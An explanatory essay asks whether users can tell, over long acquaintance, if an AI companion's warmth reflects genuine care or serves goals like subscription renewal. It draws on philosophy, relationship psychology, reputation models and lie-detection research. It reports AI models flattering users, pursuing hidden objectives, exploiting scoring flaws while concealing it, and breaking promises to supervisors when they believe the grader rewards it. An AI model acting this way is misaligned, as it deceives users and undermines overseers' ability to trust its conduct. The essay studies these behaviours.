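# Can people tell over time whether an AI system's care is genuine or serves another goal?

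## What genuine and instrumental care mean, and what counts as telling them apart

AI companions are chat programs that play the part of a friend, a partner or a confidant. They run on large language models, as ChatGPT does, and keep a name, a steady personality and some memory of earlier conversations. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion. Such a system can be warm to the same person for months. The system may have something that amounts to concern for that person, or its warmth may serve a further end, such as longer use, more sales, better ratings or an undisclosed aim. People face the same uncertainty about one another and commonly rely on time to settle it. It is less clear that time helps with an AI system, because long acquaintance might expose insincere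 care but might equally make the user stop checking for it.

Suppose a woman writes to her AI companion every night after work. It asks about her day, brings up her mother's illness without a reminder, and comforts her. The company behind it depends on monthly subscriptions, and its engineers have repeatedly kept whichever version of the model held subscribers longest. The messages could all be true, and she may well sleep better because of them. But they would read the same whether the system had some concern for her or had only learned to talk in the way that keeps people paying. Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), based on interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, starts from the fact that the companies profit when users invest in the relationship.

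### Care that would survive the loss of its reward

Genuine care is concern for a person's good for its own sake, and it persists when it serves no other goal. Instrumental care is caring behaviour that someone keeps up because it serves another goal, and it would change if it stopped serving that goal. A long record of kindness can fit either definition, because the circumstances that would distinguish them may never arise.

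The philosopher Philip Pettit defines love, honesty and respect in this way. *Restating the claims*, his reply to critics of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, argues that giving someone love requires both providing care and being disposed to provide it across a range of other circumstances. A fair-weather friend provides care but lacks that disposition. The range includes only circumstances in which the other person still needs the care, no weightier consideration overrides that need, and you are still capable of acting. A friend who stops visiting because of a stroke has therefore not been shown to be false, and neither has a companion app whose servers are down. A better test is a change that removes the carer's reward but leaves the need as it was. For the woman and her companion, that means asking what the messages would be like if comforting her no longer made her more likely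 to renew.

Pettit argues that she has reason to mind even if the reward is in no danger of disappearing, because we treat risks from another's will differently from risks of nature. We are content with good odds against a virus, but when another party decides how things go, we want the benefit to be secure even in unlikely cases. A loving disposition gives some of that security because the lover does not keep recalculating whether the care is worthwhile. Pettit adds that gold-diggers keep the disposition to sponge even after their victim has lost the money, so the loss ends their attentions without changing them.

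Psychologists draw a related distinction between communal and exchange relationships. Clark and Mills, in *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (1979), call a relationship communal when it is appropriate to give a benefit because the other person needs it, and exchange when it is appropriate to give one because one has received one. Communal relationships are usually with friends and relatives, and exchange relationships with strangers and business contacts. Clark, Powell and colleagues, in *Recipient's Mood, Relationship Type, and Helping* (1987), showed that the difference affects how much people help. In one experiment, a busy research assistant asked 39 students to put some index cards in alphabetical order before starting their own task. Students who had scored high on a questionnaire about communal attitudes sorted more cards. In another experiment, the researchers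 produced a communal attitude by giving students the impression that a stranger was free and keen to meet new people. Those students also helped more, and more still when the stranger was sad.

In that second experiment, people who were generous at the prospect of a new friend may have been trying to win the friend over. The psychologist Daniel Batson questioned the whole distinction between communal and exchange relationships. Clark and Mills replied in *The Difference between Communal and Exchange Relationships* (1993) that ingratiation cannot explain all the findings, and that the distinction stands even if some people follow communal norms for reasons other than altruism. The reply is sound, but it leaves "communal" describing the rules of a relationship, which a person can follow from any motive. An AI companion can follow them flawlessly, giving comfort on demand and never counting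 favours, while the company charges the user every month. So communal behaviour is weak evidence of genuine care, although people ordinarily rely on it.

### Mixed motives

Payment alone does not make care instrumental. A nurse who would leave the ward if the hospital stopped paying may still sit with a frightened patient after the shift has ended. The economist Nancy Folbre, in *Caring Labor*, holds that care work is usually intrinsically motivated even when it is paid. *The business of care*, a study of workers at a care provider called Oakwood, offers small-scale support for this. Five of six new recruits said they chose the job because they wanted to help or to be true to their own nature. The company knew this, and its handbook promised staff that the best benefit of the job was the feeling of making a difference. The employer could therefore make use of the carers' sincere concern.

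The test should ask which parts of the conduct depend on the reward, and how much reward it would take to change them. Asking only whether the care would stop if the money stopped is too crude, because a nurse's presence on the ward depends on the salary, but the nurse's honesty with patients may not. A companion app that closes a lapsed account resembles a nurse who resigns when the salary stops. If the app talks a user out of seeing friends because lonely users renew more often, the reward is changing how it treats the user.

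### Whose goal the warmth serves

A human carer's motive and conduct belong to one person, but an AI companion has several parties behind it, so the question of whether its care is genuine can be about any of them.

A hidden goal is an aim that shapes what an AI system says to a user and that nobody discloses to that user. It can enter through training or through instructions. Training may leave the model with a learned goal, which is a tendency to produce whatever brings about some result. The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, may add standing instructions that the user never sees, such as to mention a paid upgrade when the user sounds lonely. The company that trains the model also has a business, which determines what it trains and pays for even when no instruction mentions money. Smith, Eslami and colleagues, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), point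 out that whether a hidden goal comes from training or instructions, the user may experience the result simply as personal or helpful advice.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), compare the arrangement between a provider, an AI system and a user to that between parents, a nanny and a child. The nanny has a contract with the parents and a relationship of care with the child, whom the nanny may come to love. The comparison fails in two places. Parents care about the child for its own sake and will soften the parting if they have to let the nanny go, whereas a provider has no such built-in interest in the user. The nanny can also develop a concern that no contract requires, which in Earp and colleagues' view a present-day AI system cannot. They also note that somebody who runs an open-source model on a home computer may have no paying relationship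 with any provider. In that case there is no business motive, but the model still has whatever goal it learned in training.

A company's motives and its model's can differ in either direction. A company that wants only revenue might end up with a model that would serve users' good even when doing so reduced revenue, much as Oakwood did with its carers. A company with better intentions might fail to train what it hoped for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its published constitution for them that it wants Claude's helpfulness to come from genuine care for users and their long-term wellbeing. This is good evidence of Anthropic's aim, but much weaker evidence of what the training produced.

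Users sometimes learn about the company's level abruptly. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of Replika, removed sexual roleplay from the app, and people who had talked to the same companion for months or years described it as "cold" and "a different person". Lange uses the episode to argue that the provider can change how the companion engages without having to answer to the user, a power that no third party has over a human friendship. The episode shows that the company controls the warmth, but it doesn't establish that the earlier warmth was a trick, since a company could make the same change to protect its users.

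### How training can produce warmth without concern

Developers commonly finish training a chat model by having people, or another model standing in for them, compare possible replies. The developer turns those preferences into a score and trains the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Warm and agreeable replies tend to please people, and Smith and colleagues note that this kind of training can reward flattery and agreement by accident. A developer that scores replies by how long users stay, or how often they return, also trains the model to be warm. Lange lists training for continued engagement among the ways makers of AI companions foster attachment.

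Approval training doesn't require anyone to measure whether the user is better off. It strengthens comforting responses when they earn approval, including false ones when they earn more approval than an unwelcome truth. Such training could still produce a real disposition to help people. But where the scorer likes helpful answers, a disposition to please the scorer would also earn high marks, so the marks cannot show which disposition the training has produced.

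In July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI published a way of separating the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), studied the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its users behave identically for as long as the grader rewards what users want. So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers which implied that the grader prefers one thing while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. If *f* is some feature of the model's work, *G* the grader and *D* the opposing party, the measure is

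rate of *f* when *G* wants *f* and *D* does not, minus rate of *f* when *D* wants *f* and *G* does not.

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader's wishes over the opposing party's. The test includes an opposing party because only a conflict between the two shows whose wishes the model is following. When the researchers changed only one party's supposed wishes, the model's behaviour shifted, but it might have inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing. Similarly, if an AI companion grows warmer after learning that warmth increases sales, it may be trying to increase sales, or it may have concluded that users like warmth.

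One test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could not finish without that tool. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run, before any safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

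Someone who watched only the second late copy would have seen it keep its word about nine times in ten, and could reasonably have called it honest. This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model's good conduct can depend on an aim other than the one it appears to serve. However, the evidence comes from coding work in unfinished models, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency can vary with context, so a model may attend to graders in tasks that resemble its training and behave differently in ordinary chat. Nobody has reported the same measurement on a companion app.

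### Whether a model can care at all

Some philosophers would say the question is already settled, because software cannot care about anyone. Earp and colleagues come close to this view. They assume that present systems have no experiences, and hold that care in close human relationships means being moved by concern for the other's wellbeing for its own sake. On their account, an AI system's helpfulness depends on programming that other people chose, often for commercial reasons. They add that giving attention to one person means something because human attention is scarce, while a model can attend to a very large number of users at once. It may never be capable of the kind of love that people need.

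There is a serious opposing case. Lange cites John Danaher as a defender of robot friendship and Sven Nyholm as allowing that relationships between people and robots can be genuine though lopsided. The behaviourist argument starts from the fact that we don't inspect a human friend's inner life either. We judge friends by what they do over time and in varied circumstances. If a machine's conduct matched a friend's closely enough, it would be hard to say what further evidence we had been relying on in the human case. Shannon Vallor's reply, in effect, is to ask whether the machine has any inner life behind that conduct.

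Programming alone seems a weak reason to call an AI's care fake, since upbringing also shapes people's dispositions and nobody calls a kind person's kindness fake because kind parents instilled it. Lange recognizes this and instead emphasizes the provider's continuing power to alter or end the companion's way of responding. But that power doesn't determine what the model is like today. In Pettit's gold-digger example, the loss of the victim's fortune exposes a disposition that was there all along, whereas retraining a model may replace one disposition with another. A companion could therefore pass every test of care one day and be a different system the next, leaving its user in a bad position despite having judged it correctly.

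The question about behaviour remains whether or not care requires feeling. Two AI companions might both feel nothing yet treat a lonely user differently as she recovers. One encourages her to ring her sister and mentions that she might not need the subscription any more, while the other finds reasons for her to stay. This difference matters to her life, and we can describe it without a theory of consciousness. For an AI system, "genuine care" can therefore mean conduct that would keep serving the user's good even when doing so served no other goal. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. Readers who think care requires feeling may prefer another name for it.

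### What there is to detect

A user who "sees through" an AI system might have discovered any of four things. She might realise that she is talking to an AI, though this is a discovery only if someone has concealed it. Users of a companion app know it from the day they sign up and learn nothing from it about the system's aims. She might notice that the system's replies keep steering her in one direction. She might work out what it is steering her toward, such as staying in the conversation, buying the upgrade or dropping a friend. Or she might learn why it is steering her, which means knowing whether the cause is an operator's instruction, the company's choice of what to train for, or a goal that the model picked up without anyone intending it.

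People can notice that an AI is steering them without knowing what it is steering them toward, or whether somebody intended it. A participant in a pilot study by Smith and colleagues sensed that a chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A user who catches her AI companion pleading when she says goodbye has noticed steering and may also know its target, but she still cannot tell whether somebody instructed the companion to plead.

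Recognition, which means noticing or reporting that one is being steered, also differs from resistance, which means not doing or believing what one is being steered towards. A stubborn user may resist a sales pitch without recognising it, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that people can recognise manipulation and go along with it anyway. An experiment that measures only changed opinions or purchases therefore measures resistance and provides little evidence about recognition.

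To tell genuine from instrumental care, a person must also judge the two differently. Someone who distrusts every AI companion will be right about all the exploitative ones but wrong about any that genuinely care. To test whether users can tell the difference, researchers need systems of both kinds and must count false alarms as well as misses.

### The problem of ground truth

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. For a companion on the market, nobody can just look it up. The company can check its own instructions and revenue targets, but no document records the model's learned goal, and the model's account of itself is another product of the same training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, where they write that on a real model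 "we have no ground truth". They therefore tested the measure on three models, each of which they had deliberately trained to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

Researchers who study detection also plant the goal themselves. Some train it into the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system while hiding that it did so; four teams had investigated the original as an exercise. Others write the goal into the operator's instructions, which takes less work. Smith and colleagues did this when they had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Either way, the researchers know the right answer and can check people's guesses against it.

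An exploitative goal planted by a researcher's instruction may produce cruder behaviour than one that developed through years of selection for subscription renewals, and an ethics board will not let anyone test this by exploiting lonely people for a year. No known experiment has planted such a goal in an AI companion and followed its users for many months. Researchers also decide how well to hide the goal. In the pilot study by Smith and colleagues, 12 volunteers talked to an early version of the chatbot, and its manipulation was often so obvious that they recognised it unaided. The team then made it subtler for the main experiment. The detection rate in such a study therefore depends on both how perceptive the users are and how well the designers hide the goal, and the designers of a commercial companion may have more practice at hiding one.

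## What a long relationship can reveal about motives in theory

An observation is evidence about a motive only if one motive would have made it more likely than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence,

odds on genuine care after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

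A long relationship can help a person judge whether an AI companion cares about them only if a companion that cares and one that serves another goal sometimes behave differently, and the person can notice when they do. Suppose a woman writes to her companion every night, and this evening it asks about her mother. If it would have asked whether it cared about her or only aimed to keep her subscribed, the question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds that it cares stay the same, even after a thousand such evenings.

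### Three hundred conversations without a slip

Suppose she starts out 50% confident that her companion's care is genuine. She assumes that a companion whose care is instrumental would slip in 1% of conversations, while a genuine one never would. After ten months of nightly conversations, about 300 in all, she has seen no slip. The chance of an instrumental companion getting through them all is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so her confidence that the care is genuine rises to 1/(1 + 0.049), about 95%.

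Out of 1,000 genuine companions and 1,000 insincere ones, all the genuine ones and about 49 of the insincere ones would still have a clean record, so about 95% of the companions with clean records (1,000 out of 1,049) would be genuine. But if insincere companions never slip in ordinary conversation, all 2,000 have a clean record and half of them are insincere. In that case she has learned nothing, even though her arithmetic was right, because her confidence came entirely from the 1% slip rate she assumed.

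The error starts to matter when she gets real evidence. One evening she mentions that she might use the app less, and the companion talks her out of it. If a genuine companion would do something this self-serving with probability 10%, perhaps through misreading her mood, and an instrumental one with probability 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1/8. A newcomer who started at 50% would fall to about 11%. She falls from 95% to about 72%, and probably carries on as before. But if instrumental companions never slip otherwise, she should also be at 11%.

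Her confidence would be justified if the 1% were true. About 100 of the 1,000 genuine companions and 39 of the 49 surviving insincere ones would produce the self-serving evening, so she would be right to be 72% confident that hers is genuine. People who give an old friend the benefit of the doubt often reason well in this way. But she needs evidence for the 1% from outside the relationship, such as a record of how soon other users caught exploitative companions. She must also be able to recognise a slip, and each conversation must be a fresh chance for one. If the companion would slip only when she tried to cancel, and she has never tried, she has no relevant observations.

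| What she assumes about insincere companions | Belief in sincerity after 300 clean conversations | Belief after one self-serving act |
|---|---|---|
| They slip in 1% of conversations | 95% | 72% |
| They slip in 0.1% of conversations | 57% | 14% |
| Half slip in 1% of conversations, half never slip | 66% | 19% |
| They never slip in ordinary conversation | 50% | 11% |

In the third row, her belief can never pass two-thirds, however long the relationship lasts, because a clean record can't rule out an insincere companion that never slips.

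### Honesty as an investment

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and nothing binds the sender to its truth. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that play games with one another, notes that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the sender's. But *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that cheap talk cannot separate types of sender if every type gains from the listener's cooperation, because they would all send whichever message won the most cooperation. This applies to an AI companion's endearments, since even a caring companion can do more for a user who trusts it.

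A record of accurate and useful statements is better evidence of a speaker's motives than endearments are. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how much such a record should count. In the model, a listener depends on an informed speaker who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. In each round the speaker learns a fact and reports it truly or falsely. The listener acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie identifies the speaker as an enemy, and the listener ignores everything the speaker says after that.

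The enemy can therefore lie effectively only once. While little is at stake, the enemy tells the truth, because a lie would gain less than the lost trust is worth. Each true report increases the listener's trust, which makes the eventual lie more valuable. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies. Romance fraud follows the same pattern, with a long courtship before the large request for money.

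How much the listener learns along the way depends on how tempted the enemy was. If the listener puts probability *p* on facing a friend, and an enemy would have told the truth in this round with probability *t*, then a true report moves *p* to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

If *p*, the listener's probability that the speaker is a friend, starts at 50% and an enemy is equally likely to lie or tell the truth, a true report raises *p* to 67%. If an enemy is certain to tell the truth, the report leaves *p* at 50%. Honesty in small matters is therefore poor evidence of friendship, because an enemy would be honest about them too, though the listener still benefits from the true reports. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

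An AI companion could follow the same course without anyone planning it. Training that rewards renewed subscriptions could produce a system that is frank where frankness doesn't affect renewals and slanted where it does. Sobel's model fits less well in another respect, because the enemy in it wants the opposite of what the listener wants, whereas a company and its user both gain from many of the same conversations. Harmful moments are therefore rarer, and the user has fewer chances to learn from them.

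People fell for this tactic in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021). Students played a version of Sobel's game over twenty rounds, in which the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more by misleading the receiver. About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth round, twice the share that standard game theory predicts. They earned an average of 361 points over those five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who had lied sooner. Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% trusted the fifth more than any before it, while 24% became cautious.

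Ettinger and Jehiel can explain these results by assuming that three-quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows how often human senders lie overall and assumes that the rate is the same in every round. The woman with her 1% per conversation makes the same assumption. In sessions where the receivers knew what the senders were paid for, the tactic still worked for the first two games and then lost its advantage. Those receivers could learn over several games, and the experimenters told them after every round whether the message had been true, but a user of a companion app gets neither the repeated games nor the feedback.

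When the companion persuades the woman to stay in, she never learns how the evening with her sister would have gone, and that missing feedback matters in itself. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a phone seller who gives up a sale by admitting that a phone is poor, in order to be believed about the next one. Buyers see only part of how the seller's messages turn out. If they correct for what they can't see, the seller does best by always being honest or always deceiving, and gains nothing from managing credibility, but few people make that correction in private life.

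Deceivers are also harder to detect when honest speakers make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers who can be honestly wrong, such as financial gurus. A false forecast then no longer proves bad faith, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of it. Language models make many innocent errors, so bad advice from an AI companion could also pass as an honest mistake. In a market experiment reported in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts with a reputation to protect told fewer lies that investors could later detect, but no fewer deniable ones. If an insincere companion under commercial pressure followed the same pattern, it would be accurate about the price of the upgrade, which the woman can check, but slanted about whether her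 sister really understands her, which is harder to check.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others observe conduct imperfectly, nobody can indefinitely maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if their type were known. This supports patience, because small departures accumulate until observers work out whom they are dealing with. The theorem is compatible with Benabou and Laroque's result, since suspicion can approach certainty without the listener ever having proof. But it concerns the very long run and does not specify when the woman would find out. It also does not apply to a partner for whom kindness remains advantageous indefinitely, because that partner has no reason to depart from it.

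Restraint is also ambiguous. An honest financial adviser may keep quiet about a good stock because a dishonest one with surplus stock to sell would recommend it too. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that if honest advisers care enough about being believed later, their advice can become completely uninformative. A developer could likewise train a companion so hard to avoid sounding like a salesman that it failed to mention a paid feature that would help the woman. She might then count its silence in its favour.

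### Strain tests

Sobel's listener learns from the rounds in which the speaker could have gained by lying. Psychologists who study couples have a similar idea, which they call a strain test. It is one kind of diagnostic situation, in which the other party's interests conflict with yours, so that genuine and instrumental care lead to different acts. Shallcross and Simpson (2012), in *Trust and Responsiveness in Strain-Test Situations*, give the example of Sally, who is offered a very good job across the country, and her partner Harry, who would have to uproot his life to go with her. Sally can learn something about Harry's motives from his answer that she could not learn from years of pleasant dinners with him.

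If, as in the earlier example, a genuine companion avoids the self-serving act 90% of the time and an instrumental one 20% of the time, avoiding it once favors genuine care by a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Even if an instrumental companion slipped in 1% of ordinary conversations, as the woman generously assumes, she would need about 150 of them without a slip to get as much evidence.

Strain tests become more common over time, at least between people. Shallcross and Simpson report that John Holmes and John Rempel (1989) argued these tests are rare early on, because two people who hardly depend on each other have little to disagree about. Conflicts multiply as the two come to depend on each other more, and trust should grow most when one partner makes a substantial sacrifice, expecting nothing in return, while the other is vulnerable. Jeffry Simpson's *Psychological foundations of trust* (2007)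 builds the strain test into a general account of trust between two people, in which each partner's existing level of trust affects whether they enter such a situation and how they interpret what the other does in it.

Trusting people find it hard to read a partner's behaviour correctly. Shallcross and Simpson filmed 92 couples as each partner in turn asked for something that would require a major sacrifice from the other. Trained observers then rated how accommodating the other partner had been. People with high trust in their partners thought they had received more accommodation than the observers saw, and their trust rose more when the discussion was more threatening. The woman in the worked example recognised the self-serving act but gave it too little weight, whereas some of these people seem to have misperceived the act itself. Their charity may also have helped their relationships,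 since a decent partner often responds in kind, but the same habit would protect a partner who wasn't decent.

*A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel's retrospective on four decades of this work, describes trust as largely self-sustaining. People minimise or reinterpret a single act of disregard by a partner with a good history. In a two-year study of couples, whether people credited their partner with good motives, even after bad behaviour, predicted changes in trust better than the outcome of their conflicts did. But repeated disappointments become hard to explain away, and once doubts take hold, people reinterpret the past as well. A single infidelity or callously broken confidence can destroy trust.

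The first difficulty with an AI companion is knowing when a test is taking place. Sally knows what Harry would lose from the move. The woman doesn't know whether her companion's training rewarded long conversations, renewals or high ratings, so she can't tell which of her requests go against that training. She can guess at a few, such as asking whether the upgrade is worth the money or saying that she has made a new friend, but the developer can make the same guesses and train the model to respond well to those. She would learn more from a conflict that nobody had foreseen, but she would also be less likely to recognise it.

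### Whether sincere feeling is hard to fake

The discussion so far has treated kindness as a series of moves that anyone could choose to make. The economist Robert Frank rejected that view in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his argument that emotions are commitment devices. On this view, guilt stops people from cheating even when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when punishing does them more harm than good. A person with such feelings is a good partner because the feelings override calculation.

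The person gains from this only if others can tell. Frank argues that they can, because feeling shows in the face, voice and bearing. People control these imperfectly, so someone who lacks the feeling cannot fake its signs at will. If he is right, signs of warmth are more common among people who feel it. The signs' likelihood ratio is therefore above 1 from the first meeting, and further acquaintance should sharpen the judgement. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later tested a version of the claim on strangers.

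*Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, ties Frank's theory to David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy even when defecting would benefit you more. It notes that Gauthier's idea has met devastating criticism, and asks how much of Frank's theory can be kept without its game-theoretic model. The criticism bears mainly on why such a disposition would be rational or stable. Even if it is correct, a blush could still be hard to produce on purpose, and that narrower claim is the one that matters for detecting motives.

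Frank's signal doesn't carry over well to text from a language model, because it depends on something outside the sender's control connecting the feeling to its expression. When a developer trains a model on ratings or renewals, the training directly shapes the expression. The model can produce tender words just as easily whatever goal it has learned, and the user sees no sacrifice. A friend who answers at two in the morning has given up sleep, whereas an AI companion would have answered anyone. A catch in a synthetic voice is no better evidence, because the system generates that too.

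People still respond to signals that take little effort to send. *Predictable and predictive emotions* starts from the observation that strangers known to have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies. Words alone can evidently restore trust, even between people who will never see each other's faces. How far that trust is warranted depends on how well the words predict later conduct. A human apology may come from shame, which makes a second betrayal less likely. Nobody has shown a comparable link between a model's apology and its later conduct.

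Training an AI system to be warm might still have side effects that users can detect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to agree with users. A user who checked a companion's statements against other sources could notice these problems. But a well-meaning company might produce them as easily as a cynical one.

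Acts that cost the provider money are closer to what Frank had in mind. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* also proves that messages regain some information if they cost one type of sender even slightly more than another. When a companion reminds the woman to cancel before her free trial ends, its company loses revenue, and an exploitative company would mind that more than a caring one. The reminder is better evidence of care than any number of endearments, though a company could see it as a good investment if it expected to win years of loyalty.

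### How time can expose an insincere partner

More conversations give an insincere companion more chances to slip and reveal its motives. If it slips in 0.1% of conversations, there is a 26% chance of at least one slip in 300 conversations and a 95% chance in 3,000. One person would need more than eight years of nightly conversations to reach 3,000, but ten users who compare notes would reach it together in ten months. Comparing notes may be the most promising way to use time, because many users talk to copies of the same model. They can also discover patterns that no single user could see, such as the same "spontaneous" confession made to all of them, or a change of tone whenever a subscription is about to lapse. This works only if they describe what happened accurately and at least one of them recognizes the slip.

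The stakes also change over a long relationship. Over two years the woman may fall ill, lose her job, meet someone or run short of money, and each change alters what would be good for her and for the company. A companion that served both interests in the first month may later have to favour one. By Sobel's reasoning, a month of such conflicts could reveal more about its motives than a year without them.

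Inconsistency is weaker evidence of false motives in an AI system than in a person. A human impostor has to keep track of an invented life, and the longer the pretence lasts, the more details there are to contradict. Language models also contradict themselves for innocent reasons, including gaps in memory and chance variation between replies, so a contradiction is about as likely whether or not the care is genuine. A pattern in the inconsistency would be stronger evidence, for instance if an AI companion forgot a user's plans with friends but never her subscription renewal date. Whenever the company retrains the model, the user may have to start gathering evidence again.

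### How time can entrench trust

An AI companion that remembers 300 conversations with a user also has information from all of them about what she finds convincing. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) showed that a chatbot that adapts to a user's views can mislead her even if she is perfectly rational. They simulated a user and a chatbot discussing a yes-or-no question for 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and makes a claim about one of them. With probability π, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random.

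Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. For a user who never suspected flattery, the share of conversations that ended this way rose from almost zero at π = 0 to half at π = 1. A chatbot that invented claims without regard to her opinion misled her less often at every level of π, so tailoring claims to her opinion added to the harm done by falsehood.

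They then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her and estimated π as she went along. On average she learned its value, which is a point in favour of long contact. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still ended up confidently wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. The risk fell from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery was easy to detect and she stopped listening, whereas a moderate flatterer was informative often enough to keep her attention. A chatbot that could select true statements but not invent any misled this wary user more effectively than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect statistically. The simulation concerns false beliefs about the world and a chatbot with no aim beyond validation, so it bears only indirectly on motive. It does show that a user can estimate a chatbot's bias fairly well and still be misled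 by it.

Logs of real conversations contain the same kind of tailoring. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. They commonly rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user how unusual it was. When users raised counter-evidence, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it. These users' conversations had gone badly wrong, so the percentage doesn't describe ordinary use. But a misled user needs an outside opinion, and a chatbot that has learned how the user thinks is well placed to argue against it.

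The effort a user has invested can affect how she interprets her companion's behavior. By the tenth month, the woman has told her companion about her childhood, her mother's diagnosis and the end of her marriage, and she would have to start again with anyone else. If she concluded that its care was instrumental, she would also have to revise her view of those ten months. This gives her a motive, apart from any evidence, for the charitable interpretations that Rempel describes. Her effort is not evidence of the companion's aims, because she would have invested the same amount whether its care was genuine or instrumental.

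Dependence can also stop a user from testing her AI companion's motives. Shallcross and Simpson, drawing on work by Sandra Murray and John Holmes, point out that people who ask for a sacrifice risk being rejected by someone who may be their main source of comfort, and that they can reduce the risk by asking for less. A woman with several close friends can risk telling her companion that she is thinking of leaving to see how it responds. A woman who talks about her mother only with her companion may avoid that test because she would rather not know the result.

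## Experiments on lie detection between strangers, friends and partners

The worked examples so far assume that people can recognise a lie or a self-serving act when they encounter one. Psychologists have measured how often people manage this, mostly by showing them strangers who speak for about a minute. Fewer experiments follow roommates, friends and couples, but these are more relevant to whether months of contact help.

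### Judging strangers

In a standard experiment, some people tell truths and lies, usually on video, and others judge which is which. Normally half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, and no group of judges averaged more than 73%.

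The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The difference reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements as honest more often than the evidence warrants. Although the judges knew they were looking for lies, they called about 57% of the statements true. A judgement that a statement was a lie had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which would raise the probability that it was a lie from 50% to about 55%.

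A small advantage over chance could still add up over a long acquaintance. Suppose a companion makes 300 statements, either all honest or all lies, and a user with no truth bias judges each one with 54% accuracy. If her errors are independent and she goes with the majority of her verdicts, she will be right about the companion roughly nine times in ten.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2021) reports in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that different judges tend to agree about the same person, so their errors about that person are not independent. Nearly everybody reads some speakers correctly, because those speakers look honest when they are honest and shifty when they lie. Nearly everybody misjudges smooth liars and awkward people who look dishonest while telling the truth. Someone who lives with a smooth liar may make the same mistake every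 day for years.

Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which the judge already knew the speaker. But in 21 comparisons, some judges had seen or heard the speaker beforehand, and they were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Across the whole collection, judges with earlier exposure also called more statements true (62% compared with 55%, after adjustment for other differences between the experiments). So even slight acquaintance seems to make people a little more accurate and a little more trusting.

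### Belief as the default

Levine thinks that 54% overstates how accurately people judge honesty in daily life, because asking them whether a statement is honest prompts them to consider that it might be a lie. According to his truth-default theory, without such a prompt people believe what they hear, and their accuracy with lies falls close to zero. He gives the example of confederates, assistants whom psychologists often use to pose as fellow participants in experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them. This is good evidence that people rarely consider whether they are being deceived, but weaker evidence about how well they would detect deception if they did.

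Levine thinks that believing others by default serves people well, since most of what they hear is honest and most lies do them little harm. If 95 of every 100 things a partner says are true, someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time but never catches a lie. A user who believes her AI companion by default could likewise be right about it almost every evening and still miss a lie that matters.

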